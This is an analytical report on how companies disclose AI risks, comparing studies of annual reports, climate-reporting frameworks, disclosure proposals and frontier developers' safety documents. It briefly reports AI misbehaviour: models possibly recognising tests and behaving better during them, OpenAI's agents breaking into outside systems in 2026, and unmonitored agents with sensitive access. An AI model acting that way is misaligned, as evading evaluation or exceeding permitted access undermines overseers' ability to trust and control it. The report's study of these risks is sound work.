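Saeri and colleagues looked for specific AI risks rather than any mention of AI. They sampled the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They collected an annual report from each company, plus other official documents that discussed AI risk, such as sustainability reports and AI policies, 539 documents in all. A language model compared passages with a list of 24 AI risks, and a person then checked the result for every company and risk.

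The test was lenient, because a company needed only one statement recognising a risk and did not have to describe a response. Even so, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62 percent acknowledged none, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 54 to 70 percent. This estimate counts each randomly drawn company nine times, because each represented nine companies.

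| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% |
| Job losses and inequality | 3% |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 4% |
| Misalignment | 2% |
| Developers racing at the expense of safety | 0% |
| Concentration of power | 0% |

The researchers compared these results with the judgements of 272 AI experts on how likely each risk was to cause severe harm by 2030. They found no clear relationship (correlation −0.16, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). The main exception was weapons and cyberattacks, which experts rated as severe and companies often mentioned. But this category combines ordinary hacking with biological and nuclear weapons, and the other studies suggest that companies mostly mean hacking.

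Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts considered their industry vulnerable to it, but companies in "extremely vulnerable" industries still left the risk out 77 percent of the time.

Thirteen of the 100 largest companies develop general-purpose AI. In their annual reports, 11 of them acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. Discrimination already leads to lawsuits and fines, while the worst harms from misalignment are still hypothetical. Companies might therefore reasonably give discrimination more space in a report for investors, but that does not explain why 11 of the 13 left out misalignment.

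But the 15 percent figure is a poor estimate for the whole industry. The sample includes only listed companies, so it omits OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic both discuss misalignment publicly, and adding those two would raise the share to 4 of 15, or 27 percent. The sample also excludes documents about individual models, so a developer that discusses misalignment only in its system cards would count as not acknowledging it.

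Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they read the AI risk statements of 50 American companies. On average, a filing had 11 sentences on legal risks such as new regulation, 8 on competition and 5 on harms to society. None of the filings mentioned dangerous capabilities or AI's effect on jobs. The largest technology companies often attributed harms to outsiders who might misuse their models, and rarely acknowledged their own role in building them.

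The AI risks British companies mentioned most often were competition, cybersecurity and technical failures. Jaworski and Sutton's ten categories do not include misalignment. When they had a model label 96 mentions of AI risk in its own words, all the themes fitted within the ten, so the omission probably made little difference.

### How much detail they give

Jaworski and Sutton also rated how specific each passage was. A *boilerplate* passage could appear in almost any company's report. A *moderate* one names a risk area, such as regulation, but does not explain how the risk could harm the company or what the company is doing about it. A *substantive* one describes a specific mechanism and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets.

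Of the 643 reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025, 67 (10.4 percent) were rated substantive and 78.5 percent moderate, so pure boilerplate was fairly rare. The substantive reports made up 4.3 percent of all reports that year. Among reports that mention AI risk, the substantive share has stayed near 10 percent since 2023, even as the number of mentions has grown quickly.

The share of reports with at least one substantive passage is probably higher than 4.3 percent, because each report received the rating most common among its passages. A report with one substantive paragraph on cyberattacks and three moderate paragraphs on other risks would count as moderate. The researchers also checked the model against one person's reading of 474 passages. It found 97 percent of the passages about risk, and 82 percent of those it flagged actually were. The researchers give accuracy figures only for the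 subject of a passage, not for how substantive it was, and they describe the rating as approximate.

*Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, by Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell, also found more quantity than quality in what companies disclose. They reviewed 50 companies for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, and published the results in November 2025. Half were technology companies, and most of the 50 were very large. Eighty-four percent mentioned the risk of breaking laws and 80 percent mentioned cybersecurity or system failures, but only 10 percent described concerns that customers, workers or other outsiders had raised. Hardly any gave figures for AI's effects on people and society. Some mentioned their system cards in formal reports but did not include the findings.

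These percentages are generous because the reviewers credited any relevant language and included borderline cases. They judged quality by general impression and did not score it.

Technology companies were only slightly more likely than others to describe board discussion of AI (60 versus 56 percent), though they gave much more detail about management's role. Board disclosure seems to be far less common outside the largest companies. *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026) reports that the shareholder advisory firm ISS examined the documents that more than 3,000 American companies sent to shareholders before their annual meetings. Only 245 of the companies disclosed any board oversight of AI.

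Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some action on AI risk, but rarely in enough detail to link it to a particular risk. Only 68 acknowledged any of the 24 listed risks, so at least three reported action without acknowledging a risk on the list.

Only four of the 9,821 British reports described a harmful incident that AI had caused. Companies probably disclose most incidents elsewhere, if at all, so the low count is not evidence that incidents are rare.

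Jaworski and Sutton offer several explanations for the lack of detail. Annual reports tend to be cautious, many boards are new to the subject, specific disclosures could invite lawsuits, and some companies may only want to show regulators that they are aware of AI. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a change in Britain's corporate governance code may help. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, boards that follow the code must declare whether their most important internal controls worked. If reports remain vague after that, inexperience will be a less convincing explanation.

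### Why the figures differ

The studies report different figures mainly because they count different things. The table shows how each study would probably treat four sentences in the risk section of a cement maker's annual report.

| Sentence | Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues: AI in the risk section | Jaworski and Sutton: AI risk | Saeri and colleagues: one of 24 risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| We use AI to schedule our kilns. | Yes | No | No |
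| New AI laws may raise our compliance costs. | Yes | Yes, moderate | No |
| Criminals may use AI to send our staff convincing fake invoices. | Yes | Yes, moderate | Yes |
| Criminals may use AI to send our staff convincing fake invoices, so two managers must now approve every payment above $50,000. | Yes | Yes, substantive | Yes |

The second sentence probably explains much of the difference between the highest and lowest figures. American companies discuss legal and competitive risks most, but the list of 24 covers harms from AI and leaves out compliance costs and the risk of falling behind competitors. A company could therefore write several paragraphs about AI risk in its 10-K and still count among the 62 percent that acknowledged none of the risks on the list.

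The disclosure rates that studies find also depend on which documents they search. Allison-Hope and colleagues found that 64 percent of companies discussed bias or discrimination somewhere, but only 36 percent did so in financial reports, so a study limited to annual filings would miss many of these companies. Saeri and colleagues searched more kinds of documents than the studies of American filings did, yet found low rates among the largest 1,000 companies, which suggests that definitions had a larger effect than the choice of documents.

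Disclosure also varies by location. Fewer than half of the 200 companies in that sample are American, and American companies can be sued for leaving a material risk out of a 10-K. In Europe, the growth in disclosure owes more to regulation, according to The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026). Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 7 percent of worldwide turnover, so breaking the law is itself a material risk. European companies most often describe AI as a cybersecurity threat, while American companies put more emphasis on risks to their reputation.

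Counts can vary widely even for the same companies in the same year. The Conference Board found that 72 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks, using a broad definition of AI that includes robotics and automation, according to CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025). The Autonomy Institute's figure was 76 percent, but Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* explains that this was the share of companies that added or expanded AI risk language, so a company that kept a long section unchanged would not count. In December 2025, an SEC advisory committee cited a figure of only 40 percent for the share of companies that provide AI disclosures, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

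### How far the comparison with climate reporting holds

Climate reports have a similar gap between what companies mention and what they explain. In its final review, the TCFD found that only 11 percent of companies disclosed how resilient their strategies were under different climate scenarios, though far more published climate targets.

However, the two gaps are different. The 11 percent is the share of companies that addressed a difficult item at all, while Jaworski and Sutton graded how specifically companies wrote about a risk they had chosen to mention. They rated about 10 percent of those reports as substantive, but the similarity to the 11 percent is a coincidence.

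The research by Bingler and colleagues on cheap talk is a closer match, because it also separated specific statements from vague ones. It linked vagueness to growth in emissions, but none of these AI studies tests whether companies with vague disclosures manage AI worse. There is therefore less reason to treat vagueness about AI as a warning sign.

Reviewers of climate reports could check them against the TCFD's eleven recommended disclosures. Companies in general have no equivalent list for AI, and a company that barely uses AI may have nothing important to report. Most companies in the IFRS Foundation's 2024 review also published their greenhouse gas emissions, which readers can compare from year to year, but AI disclosures contain hardly any such figures.

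Saeri and colleagues liken AI disclosure today to climate disclosure before common frameworks existed. The comparison fits because AI disclosures are scattered across documents and use inconsistent terms, but a common framework may not be enough to improve their quality. Companies wrote more about cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance, yet Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether those disclosures got better.

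More detailed annual reports might still omit the most severe AI risks. A 10-K has to cover only what is material to the company and its investors, and a catastrophe caused by AI would mostly harm other people. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins rejected a proposal for additional AI disclosures in December 2025, arguing that existing rules require companies to report material information, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). Under those rules, a developer could describe its legal and competitive risks in detail and never mention misalignment if it judged that risk immaterial to investors.

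## Proposals to organise AI reporting on the four pillars

The fullest proposal for reporting on AI under the four pillars is the Partnership on AI's draft of July 2026. It recommends ten disclosures for companies that develop or use AI, but none on how a company's strategy would fare in different futures. Other proposals would use American securities filings, an international questionnaire or confidential reports to governments. The main objection to using the TCFD's framework as a model is that the TCFD designed it for investors, who would bear only a small part of the harm from an AI catastrophe.

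### The Partnership on AI's draft

The Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) are a voluntary guide for companies in any industry, and the Partnership is looking for companies to test them. The recommendations cover AI's *impacts* (its effects on people, society and the environment) as well as risks and opportunities for the company.

| Partnership on AI item | Closest TCFD item |
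|---|---|
| Governance 1: the board's oversight | Governance (a) |
| Governance 2: management's role | Governance (b) |
| Strategy 1: AI risks and opportunities, and their effects on strategy, business model and finances | Strategy (a) and (b) |
| Strategy 2: impacts of the company's AI strategy on people, society and the environment | None |
| Strategy 3: the views of stakeholders, such as workers and customers | None |
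| Impact, risk and opportunity management 1: how the company identifies, assesses and prioritises these issues, and how this fits into its overall risk management | Risk management (a) and (c) |
| Impact, risk and opportunity management 2: policies, commitments, actions and resources for managing them | Risk management (b) |
| Metrics and targets 1: how the company tracks whether its approach works | None |
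| Metrics and targets 2: the metrics it uses | Metrics and targets (a) |
| Metrics and targets 3: its goals and targets | Metrics and targets (c) |

The Partnership's proposal has no counterpart to two of the TCFD's eleven items: the resilience disclosure, which companies found the hardest to make, and greenhouse gas emissions, which has the best evidence of changing what companies do. The proposal's additions on impacts and stakeholders resemble those the TNFD made for nature.

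The draft lists details to consider under each item. Some would be very informative, such as whether the board signs off the results of AI risk assessments, whether executives face penalties for breaking the company's AI commitments, and how many people and how much money the company devotes to managing AI risk. The Partnership also suggests disclosing the share of revenue from high-risk uses, such as policing or hiring. It warns that readers are unlikely to value long descriptions of internal structures, a good lesson to take from climate reports.

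The Partnership reported that investors had found the four-part structure useful for subjects like AI, where risks are ambiguous and hard to measure. The draft gives no figures to support this, and it makes even the four headings optional.

#### An "AI dimension" for existing standards

None of the leading reporting standards has a section on AI. The Partnership on AI checked the ISSB's standards, the European Union's, the industry-specific SASB standards for investors, and the Global Reporting Initiative's standards on social and environmental impacts. All of them let companies report on a material subject that the standards do not cover. The Partnership's draft supplies what it calls an "AI dimension" for such reports, because, as *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* argues, companies need guidance on applying the standards they already use, and another standard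 would not help.

This choice avoids years of negotiation, since a company can use the draft in its next report. But it also means the existing tests of materiality apply. The Partnership tells companies to leave out anything immaterial, and its draft has no list of risks that every company should address. An AI developer that considers misalignment immaterial could therefore follow all ten recommendations without mentioning it.

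#### Few numbers and no scenarios

According to the Partnership, AI metrics are at an early stage and many AI risks and impacts are "not suited to numeric measurement". It suggests combining numbers with explanation and names some possible metrics, such as incident reports, audit results and effects on jobs, but each company decides which to publish.

The caution is reasonable, because a company that reports ten AI incidents may have worse systems than one that reports two, or it may just look harder for problems. But without a short list of common measures, two banks can both follow the draft and publish figures that nobody can compare. The TNFD responded to a similar problem by choosing a set of core metrics.

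The draft deals with the future only in general terms. It has companies consider effects over the short, medium and long term, how durable their advantages are "given the pace of change", and risks about which information is incomplete. A cement maker that runs its kilns with one supplier's AI model could satisfy all of this by naming the dependency, without working out what would happen if the supplier withdrew the model, or if AI improved so quickly that competitors could redesign their plants within a year.

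The Partnership does not explain why it left out resilience. It may have thought that few companies would manage to report on it, since only about one in nine did so for climate. The omission is still serious, because the speed of AI progress is among the largest uncertainties these companies face.

### Why some writers want to copy climate reporting

Three years earlier, *AI-Related Risk* (Witzel and Bhargava, 2023) made a more ambitious proposal that the ISSB write AI into its own standards, which would make AI reporting compulsory wherever a government enforces them. In their view, AI governance had plenty of ethical principles but few methods for putting them into practice. The TCFD had already dealt with this problem for climate by covering governance, strategy and risk management as well as emissions, and the ISSB was about to turn its format into a global standard. Bhargava runs NuEnergy.ai,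 which sells software for measuring trust in AI, and Witzel is an associate there, so both could gain from such a rule.

Their best idea is a *statement of context*, in which a company first explains whether it builds, buys or hosts AI, and whether it does so for itself or for others. How much it must disclose depends on the answer. A cement maker that buys scheduling software might write a few lines, while a frontier developer would answer the full set of questions.

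Unlike the Partnership, Witzel and Bhargava included a question about resilience, meaning a company's "capacity to adjust to the uncertainties" that AI creates. They adapted it from the ISSB's draft of IFRS S1, and the final standard kept the resilience requirement. So the Partnership had a model to follow, although neither the question nor IFRS S1 specifies any scenarios.

The paper deals only with risks to a company's finances. Its main example is the day in February 2023 when Google's shares fell 9 percent, or about $100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made a factual error. The paper also says that nothing about the AI of the time would let the technology escape human control. Its questions were designed for expensive mistakes and would need additions to cover a catastrophe. The ISSB has not taken up the proposal, and its standards still had no AI topic in July 2026.

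#### What investors might do with the information

Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, explain how better information might change what investors, insurers and customers do. They value an AI investment with the formula

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

Here RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the average return the investor expects, σ(X) is how widely returns could vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. If the expected return is $100 million, the standard deviation is $40 million and λ is 0.5, the investment is worth $80 million to the investor.

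The paper suggests that λ changes when the company knows much more than the investor. A nervous investor might act as if λ were 1 and value the same investment at $60 million, while one excited about AI might act as if it were 0.25 and value it at $90 million. Disclosure would bring both valuations back towards $80 million, so it would help companies that investors distrust and hurt those they overrate.

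Moreira Tomei and colleagues propose standard disclosures in seven areas, including data sources, energy use and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model fail. The most useful disclosure might be how much computing power a developer uses each quarter for training, safety work and running its models. Readers could track these figures over time, as they do emissions. Safety work would need an agreed definition, however, or companies could improve their figures by relabelling ordinary research.

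The paper also shows where AI risks would fit in existing reporting frameworks for several industries. In an American securities filing, for example, biased lending models would go under risk factors, while a nuclear operator would tell its regulator about failing algorithms and unauthorised access. This supports the Partnership's view that companies can add AI to the reports they already write. But the entries are mostly short lists, and the paper does not test them on real companies.

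Proponents expect standardisation to prevent "safety washing", in which a company appears careful but isn't. Climate reporting gives reason to doubt this, because companies that supported a common format still made many vague promises.

#### Whether climate reporting followed the path to copy

Saeri and colleagues argue from the history of climate reporting. In their account, it began as inconsistent voluntary disclosure, which researchers then measured systematically. A common framework followed, then a legal mandate, after which companies changed their behaviour. Saeri and colleagues place AI at the start of this path and offer their own study as the measurement step.

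The evidence cited for the last step does not fit that order. Britain's emissions rule took effect in 2013, four years before the TCFD published its recommendations. Companies cut their emissions without the four pillars, under a mandate that relied on an agreed way to count tonnes of carbon dioxide. Governments can also reverse the process, as several did in 2026 when they dropped or delayed mandatory climate reporting. This history therefore supports agreeing on measures early more than it supports adopting the TCFD's headings.

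Their own proposal is closer to this than their history suggests, because it starts from a standard set of risks. All large companies would report on a few common risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. They would also report on the risks to which experts consider their industry vulnerable and those that come with their role in building or using AI. For example, a bank that deploys AI would cover cyberattacks, fraud and the risks of several AI agents interacting. Each company would also link its safeguards to the risks they address, which the Partnership's draft does not require.

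### Proposals built on other models

#### American securities filings

In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee proposed adding AI to the filings that American listed companies already make. The SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* record 14 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions. According to Crowell & Moring, the committee wanted companies to do three things:

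- define what they mean by AI
- disclose how the board oversees it, if it does
- report, where material, how AI affects their internal operations and their products for consumers.

The committee's recommendation covers governance and part of strategy, but has no separate items on risk management processes, targets or resilience. The committee wanted to fit the guidance into existing disclosure rules rather than propose new ones. That was probably prudent, since the SEC had stopped defending its climate rule earlier that year. Even so, Commissioner Hester Peirce questioned whether AI disclosures should "force conformity" when companies use AI so differently, and Chairman Paul Atkins rejected the recommendation, which does not bind the SEC.

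*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) goes further, using the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule as its model. That rule requires a listed company to report a material cyber incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material, and to describe its cyber risk management every year in its Form 10-K. The paper proposes adding equivalent sections for AI to both forms.

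The evidence comes from 7,856 filings about AI that 1,741 companies made on the 8-K form between November 2022 and September 2025. A language model gave a positive rating to about two-thirds of the filings it could classify. Companies mostly used the form to announce deals and financial results, and rarely discussed safety. A dedicated item for AI incidents would make it harder for companies to leave out bad news.

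An incident's effect on the company's operations, customers, legal compliance or finances would determine whether the company had to report it. Strauss and colleagues prefer this to thresholds based on what a model can do, which they consider arbitrary. Investors and courts already understand the approach, but it has a large gap. If a developer found in testing that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and nothing had yet gone wrong, the finding alone might not require a report. OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026. Under this approach, whether OpenAI had to report the break-ins would have depended largely on how they affected its business.

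Rules for listed companies also miss developers whose shares do not trade publicly. Since 2012, an American company can have up to 2,000 shareholders of record, up from 500, before it must register with the SEC, and a fund that pools money from many investors can count as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues suggest counting the investors inside such funds and requiring a company to register once it has raised, for example, $1 billion privately. A stock market listing would also require a company to register, and the Partnership on AI cited offerings by OpenAI and Anthropic as one reason that investors need better information.

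#### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a voluntary scheme that companies already use, the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. It follows the 11 actions in a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023, such as assessing risks and sharing information about incidents. The first round in 2025 produced 25 reports. Saeri and colleagues note that reviewers found the answers too general and inconsistent to compare easily.

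The OECD (2026) launched a second version in May, partly to attract smaller companies. It has more structured questions, with separate ones for companies that develop models, build applications or deploy them. In one question, the OECD invites companies to describe situations in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk, which is closer to catastrophic risk than anything in the Partnership's draft. But Saeri and colleagues point out that a company could still describe its whole process without naming a risk it faces. Procedural questions have the same weakness in climate reports, and using 11 actions as headings instead of four pillars did not remove it.

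#### Reports to governments

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) started from safety concerns rather than investors' needs. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, which would be one of the companies reporting. They proposed that frontier developers vary what they disclose according to who receives it.

| Information | Governments | Participating developers and independent experts |
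|---|---|---|
| Current and planned training runs, training methods and expected uses | Yes | No |
| Safety test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards, security and internal risk management | Yes | Yes |

Only governments would receive the first group of information, because it is commercially sensitive. A developer would receive its competitors' safety information only if it shared its own, which gives it a reason to join. The paper acknowledges that the categories overlap, since a new alignment technique is both a safeguard and part of how a company builds its models.

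This scheme covers matters that a public report would have to leave out or describe vaguely, such as exactly how a model helped with a weapon. It also includes near misses, which an incident rule based on material effects could omit. But the public cannot see whether governments act on what they learn. The scheme requires agencies with enough security, expertise, authority and independence to use the information, and the paper acknowledges that governments would have to develop this capacity.

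Parts of the idea are now law. According to Saeri and colleagues, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. California has a similar rule for frontier developers, whose reports go to a state agency and stay confidential. Saeri and colleagues argue that confidential reporting should supplement public disclosure, because only a public record lets outsiders compare companies.

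### Whether a report for investors can cover a catastrophe

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $500 million. A report that covered only the risk to shareholders' money would therefore leave out at least 95 percent of the expected harm, and shareholders would have no financial reason to pay to prevent that part. Moreira Tomei and colleagues recognise that the formula they use has the same limit, because its expected return leaves out harm to others unless someone adds it.

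An annual report about a whole company is also a poor place to assess a danger that depends on one model and its safeguards, either of which could change within weeks. The Partnership on AI rates how useful different documents are to different readers. For safety researchers, it gives its lowest rating to securities filings and European sustainability statements, and its highest to system cards.

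The Partnership replies that investor reporting is only "one element" of AI transparency, alongside system cards, incident reports and reports to regulators. A company-level report can also cover matters that affect every model the company releases but that a system card usually omits, such as the safety budget, the chief executive's incentives, and who would pay if a customer misused a model.

Defenders can add that under American case law, whether a possible event is material depends on its size as well as its probability, so an unlikely disaster that would destroy the company can qualify. They can also point out that many investors own shares in thousands of companies. Witzel and Bhargava use the term "beta information" for information about the costs that one company imposes on the rest of the economy, and so on an investor's other holdings. A pension fund with shares across the whole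 market would lose far more from a $10 trillion disaster than its stake in the developer, so it has a reason to want the wider harm disclosed, though not to count deaths or losses among people who own no shares. Witzel and Bhargava left this kind of disclosure for later, and the Partnership's draft does not specifically call for it.

The reply works well for governance, budgets and incentives. It works less well for the size of the catastrophic risk, because the Partnership's draft does not require a company to publish the other documents the reply depends on. Where those documents exist, readers can check them against the annual report. If a developer told investors that misalignment was immaterial while its risk report treated misalignment as a possible cause of catastrophe, readers could ask the developer to explain the difference.

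## Frontier developers' safety documents sorted by pillar

If "AI" replaces "climate" in the TCFD's eleven items, Anthropic's published safety documents meet six of them, OpenAI's meet four and Google DeepMind's meet two. All three companies explain how they identify and manage severe risks, but none fully describes how those risks affect its strategy. The documents consist largely of tests on particular models and arguments that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the TCFD format has no obvious place for either. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has found serious faults in Anthropic's tests and arguments. A reader who checked the same documents against the four pillars would have missed most of these faults.

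### The eleven items, company by company

The table relies on the companies' own safety documents. For Anthropic, these are the July 2026 version of its scaling policy, the roadmap, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. OpenAI has two policies, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, and the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes its own approach to the most serious risks. When it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation. The Google DeepMind column uses the third version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025.

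A company meets an item if a published passage answers all of it for the severe risks the document covers, and partly meets it if the passage answers only some of it. If no passage answers any of it, the item is absent. As in the TCFD's own count, the quality of the answer doesn't matter. Financial filings are excluded, so Google's parent company, Alphabet, may cover some of the missing items in those filings.

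| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (a): board oversight | Met. The board and trust receive each risk report (policy, 3.4) | Met. The board can reverse management's decisions (Preparedness Framework, Appendix B) | Absent. No account of the board's role |
| Governance (b): management's role | Met. Two named posts approve each risk report (policy, 3.4 and 4) | Met. An advisory group recommends and leadership decides (Appendix B) | Partly. Internal bodies approve safety arguments; nothing on how they report to the board |
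| Strategy (a): risks and opportunities over time | Partly. Four threats and some benefits, with hardly any time frames (policy, 1; report, 5.3) | Partly. Four risk categories, no time frames or opportunities (Governance Framework, 2.1) | Partly. Dangerous capabilities, no time frames or opportunities |
| Strategy (b): effect on business, strategy and finances | Partly. Reasons for continuing development, nothing on finances (policy, 3.3) | Absent. Only a rule for holding back a model (2.5) | Absent. Only rules for holding back a model |
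| Strategy (c): resilience under different scenarios | Partly. Planned responses to three scenarios, no results (policy, Appendix A) | Absent | Absent |
| Risk management (a): identifying and assessing risks | Met (policy, 3.3 and 3.4) | Met (2.1 to 2.4) | Met. Tests that give early warning of dangerous capabilities |
| Risk management (b): managing risks | Met (policy, 1; report, 2.11) | Met (2.5 and 3) | Met. Security and deployment safeguards for each capability |
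| Risk management (c): fit with overall risk management | Partly. Names separate policies for other risks (policy, introduction) | Partly. Mentions wider security and compliance programmes (3 and 6) | Partly. Mentions Google's other AI safety practices |
| Metrics and targets (a): metrics used | Met. Test results and a numerical threshold (report; policy, 1) | Partly. Risk tiers in words; scores appear separately for each model (2.4 and 4) | Partly. Capability levels in words; scores appear separately for each model |
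| Metrics and targets (b): emissions | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Metrics and targets (c): targets and performance | Met. Dated goals with outcomes (roadmap) | Absent | Absent |

As in climate reporting, companies do best on procedure and worst on the resilience disclosure. Anthropic gets partial credit for resilience because its policy includes three scenarios about competitors. In one, all the competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic promises to delay its own models until it matches or exceeds those measures. In another, a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, and Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up but not necessarily a delay. These promises are useful, but the policy does not estimate how Anthropic would fare in any of the scenarios, such as how much revenue it would lose during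 a long delay, so a stricter grader could reasonably mark the resilience disclosure as absent.

The emissions item has no literal counterpart. A count of serious incidents might come closest, but none of the three companies gives a total in these documents. Anthropic discloses particular lapses in its August report. According to the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, these include training a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and running agents with access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. This is unusually candid for a company document, but a list of examples doesn't show whether lapses are becoming more or less common.

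### What the table leaves out

Anthropic's case about misalignment takes up more than 65 of the risk report's 186 pages, but it gets the same mark as a good paragraph on risk management would. In it, Anthropic makes eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it knows about.

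The second of these claims rests on four arguments, each of which Anthropic considers weaker than the conclusion. It thinks its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones each make hidden pervasive misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, and its review of how it trained these models, each make it only "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are fairly independent, but to much less if they share a weakness. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and behave better during them.

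Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2 percent chance that a model is secretly and pervasively misaligned, that such a model would attempt something catastrophic, and that safeguards would stop 60 percent of attempts. The remaining risk is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 percent. If the tests are unreliable and the true chance of misalignment is 10 percent, the remaining risk is 4 percent with the same safeguards. Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model is misaligned in this way, so its conclusion depends heavily on whether the misalignment exists.

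#### Capability tests

Developers usually require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic has two tests for its threshold on automating AI research, and meeting either one is enough. The first is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is met if AI progress becomes twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

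"Twice as fast" means two years of progress in one. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, they achieve a ninefold improvement. At twice that rate, they would achieve an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a year.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold depends on the actual rate of progress, not on the difference AI makes. Suppose progress would have slowed to a threefold improvement a year without AI, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. AI would then have doubled the pace of progress, since two years of threefold improvement also yield a ninefold improvement. Anthropic would still not consider the threshold crossed. It argues that a steady trend gives little reason to expect runaway acceleration, which the threshold is meant to detect. The choice is defensible, but it matters a great deal to anyone reading the result,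 and a checklist that covers only whether a company discloses its metrics would not reveal it.

OpenAI deals with uncertain tests differently. It treats the abilities found in a one-off test as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. But its risk tiers are qualitative, so readers would need to know which test scores correspond to each tier to predict how it would classify a model.

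#### Safeguards and acceptable risk

Safeguards also need testing, because a developer can describe a safeguard accurately and still be wrong about whether it works. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points to a gap in the company's screening classifiers that lasted eleven months before Anthropic disclosed it. Even with the gap, a description of the classifiers written during those months could have met the TCFD's item on managing risk.

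After testing a model, the developer has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI does not deploy a model if it judges the risk too high, and it documents its reasons when it accepts the risk. Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The TCFD recommendations have no equivalent, because they were written to help investors price a risk and left governments to decide whether the company should impose it on other people.

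### A report for each year and a report for each model

The TCFD wanted companies to report at least once a year. That is frequent enough for a cement maker, most of whose kilns last for decades. Frontier developers release several important models in a year, and their risk assessments can change from one release to the next. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment in Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. The June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 also gave a rating of very low. By August the company rated the risk from misalignment as "low". An annual report for 2026 would reach readers after people had been using all of these models for months.

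System cards are timely because developers publish them with each model, but having to finish them by launch day leaves less time for review. In June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 card, which gave the alignment risk as "low" while the body gave it as "very low". The TCFD favoured annual financial filings partly because the finance department and the audit committee would probably review them.

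Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly available models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. Internal models that do large-scale research without supervision are always included. Between reports, the company must publish a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of concluding that an internal model is significantly more dangerous than anything it has analysed publicly.

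OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's abilities have not changed much, if the model is about as safe as before, or if a more capable model is due within a month.

A common reporting period would make companies easier to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used one for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessing the risk from AI agents that the four companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Participation was voluntary, but no developer could choose a period to suit its release schedule.

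Annual reports are still better for matters that change slowly, such as the board's duties, executive pay and the safety budget. Anthropic may soon have to publish them, since it filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, noted that the filing reveals how the company's message to investors differs from what it says elsewhere. If it lists, Anthropic could cover these matters in its annual report and refer readers to its latest risk report for the rest.

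### What the law already requires

Williams and Freund describe developers' frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. This helps explain why the companies do so well on risk management, which is also what the new laws mostly cover.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | A voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
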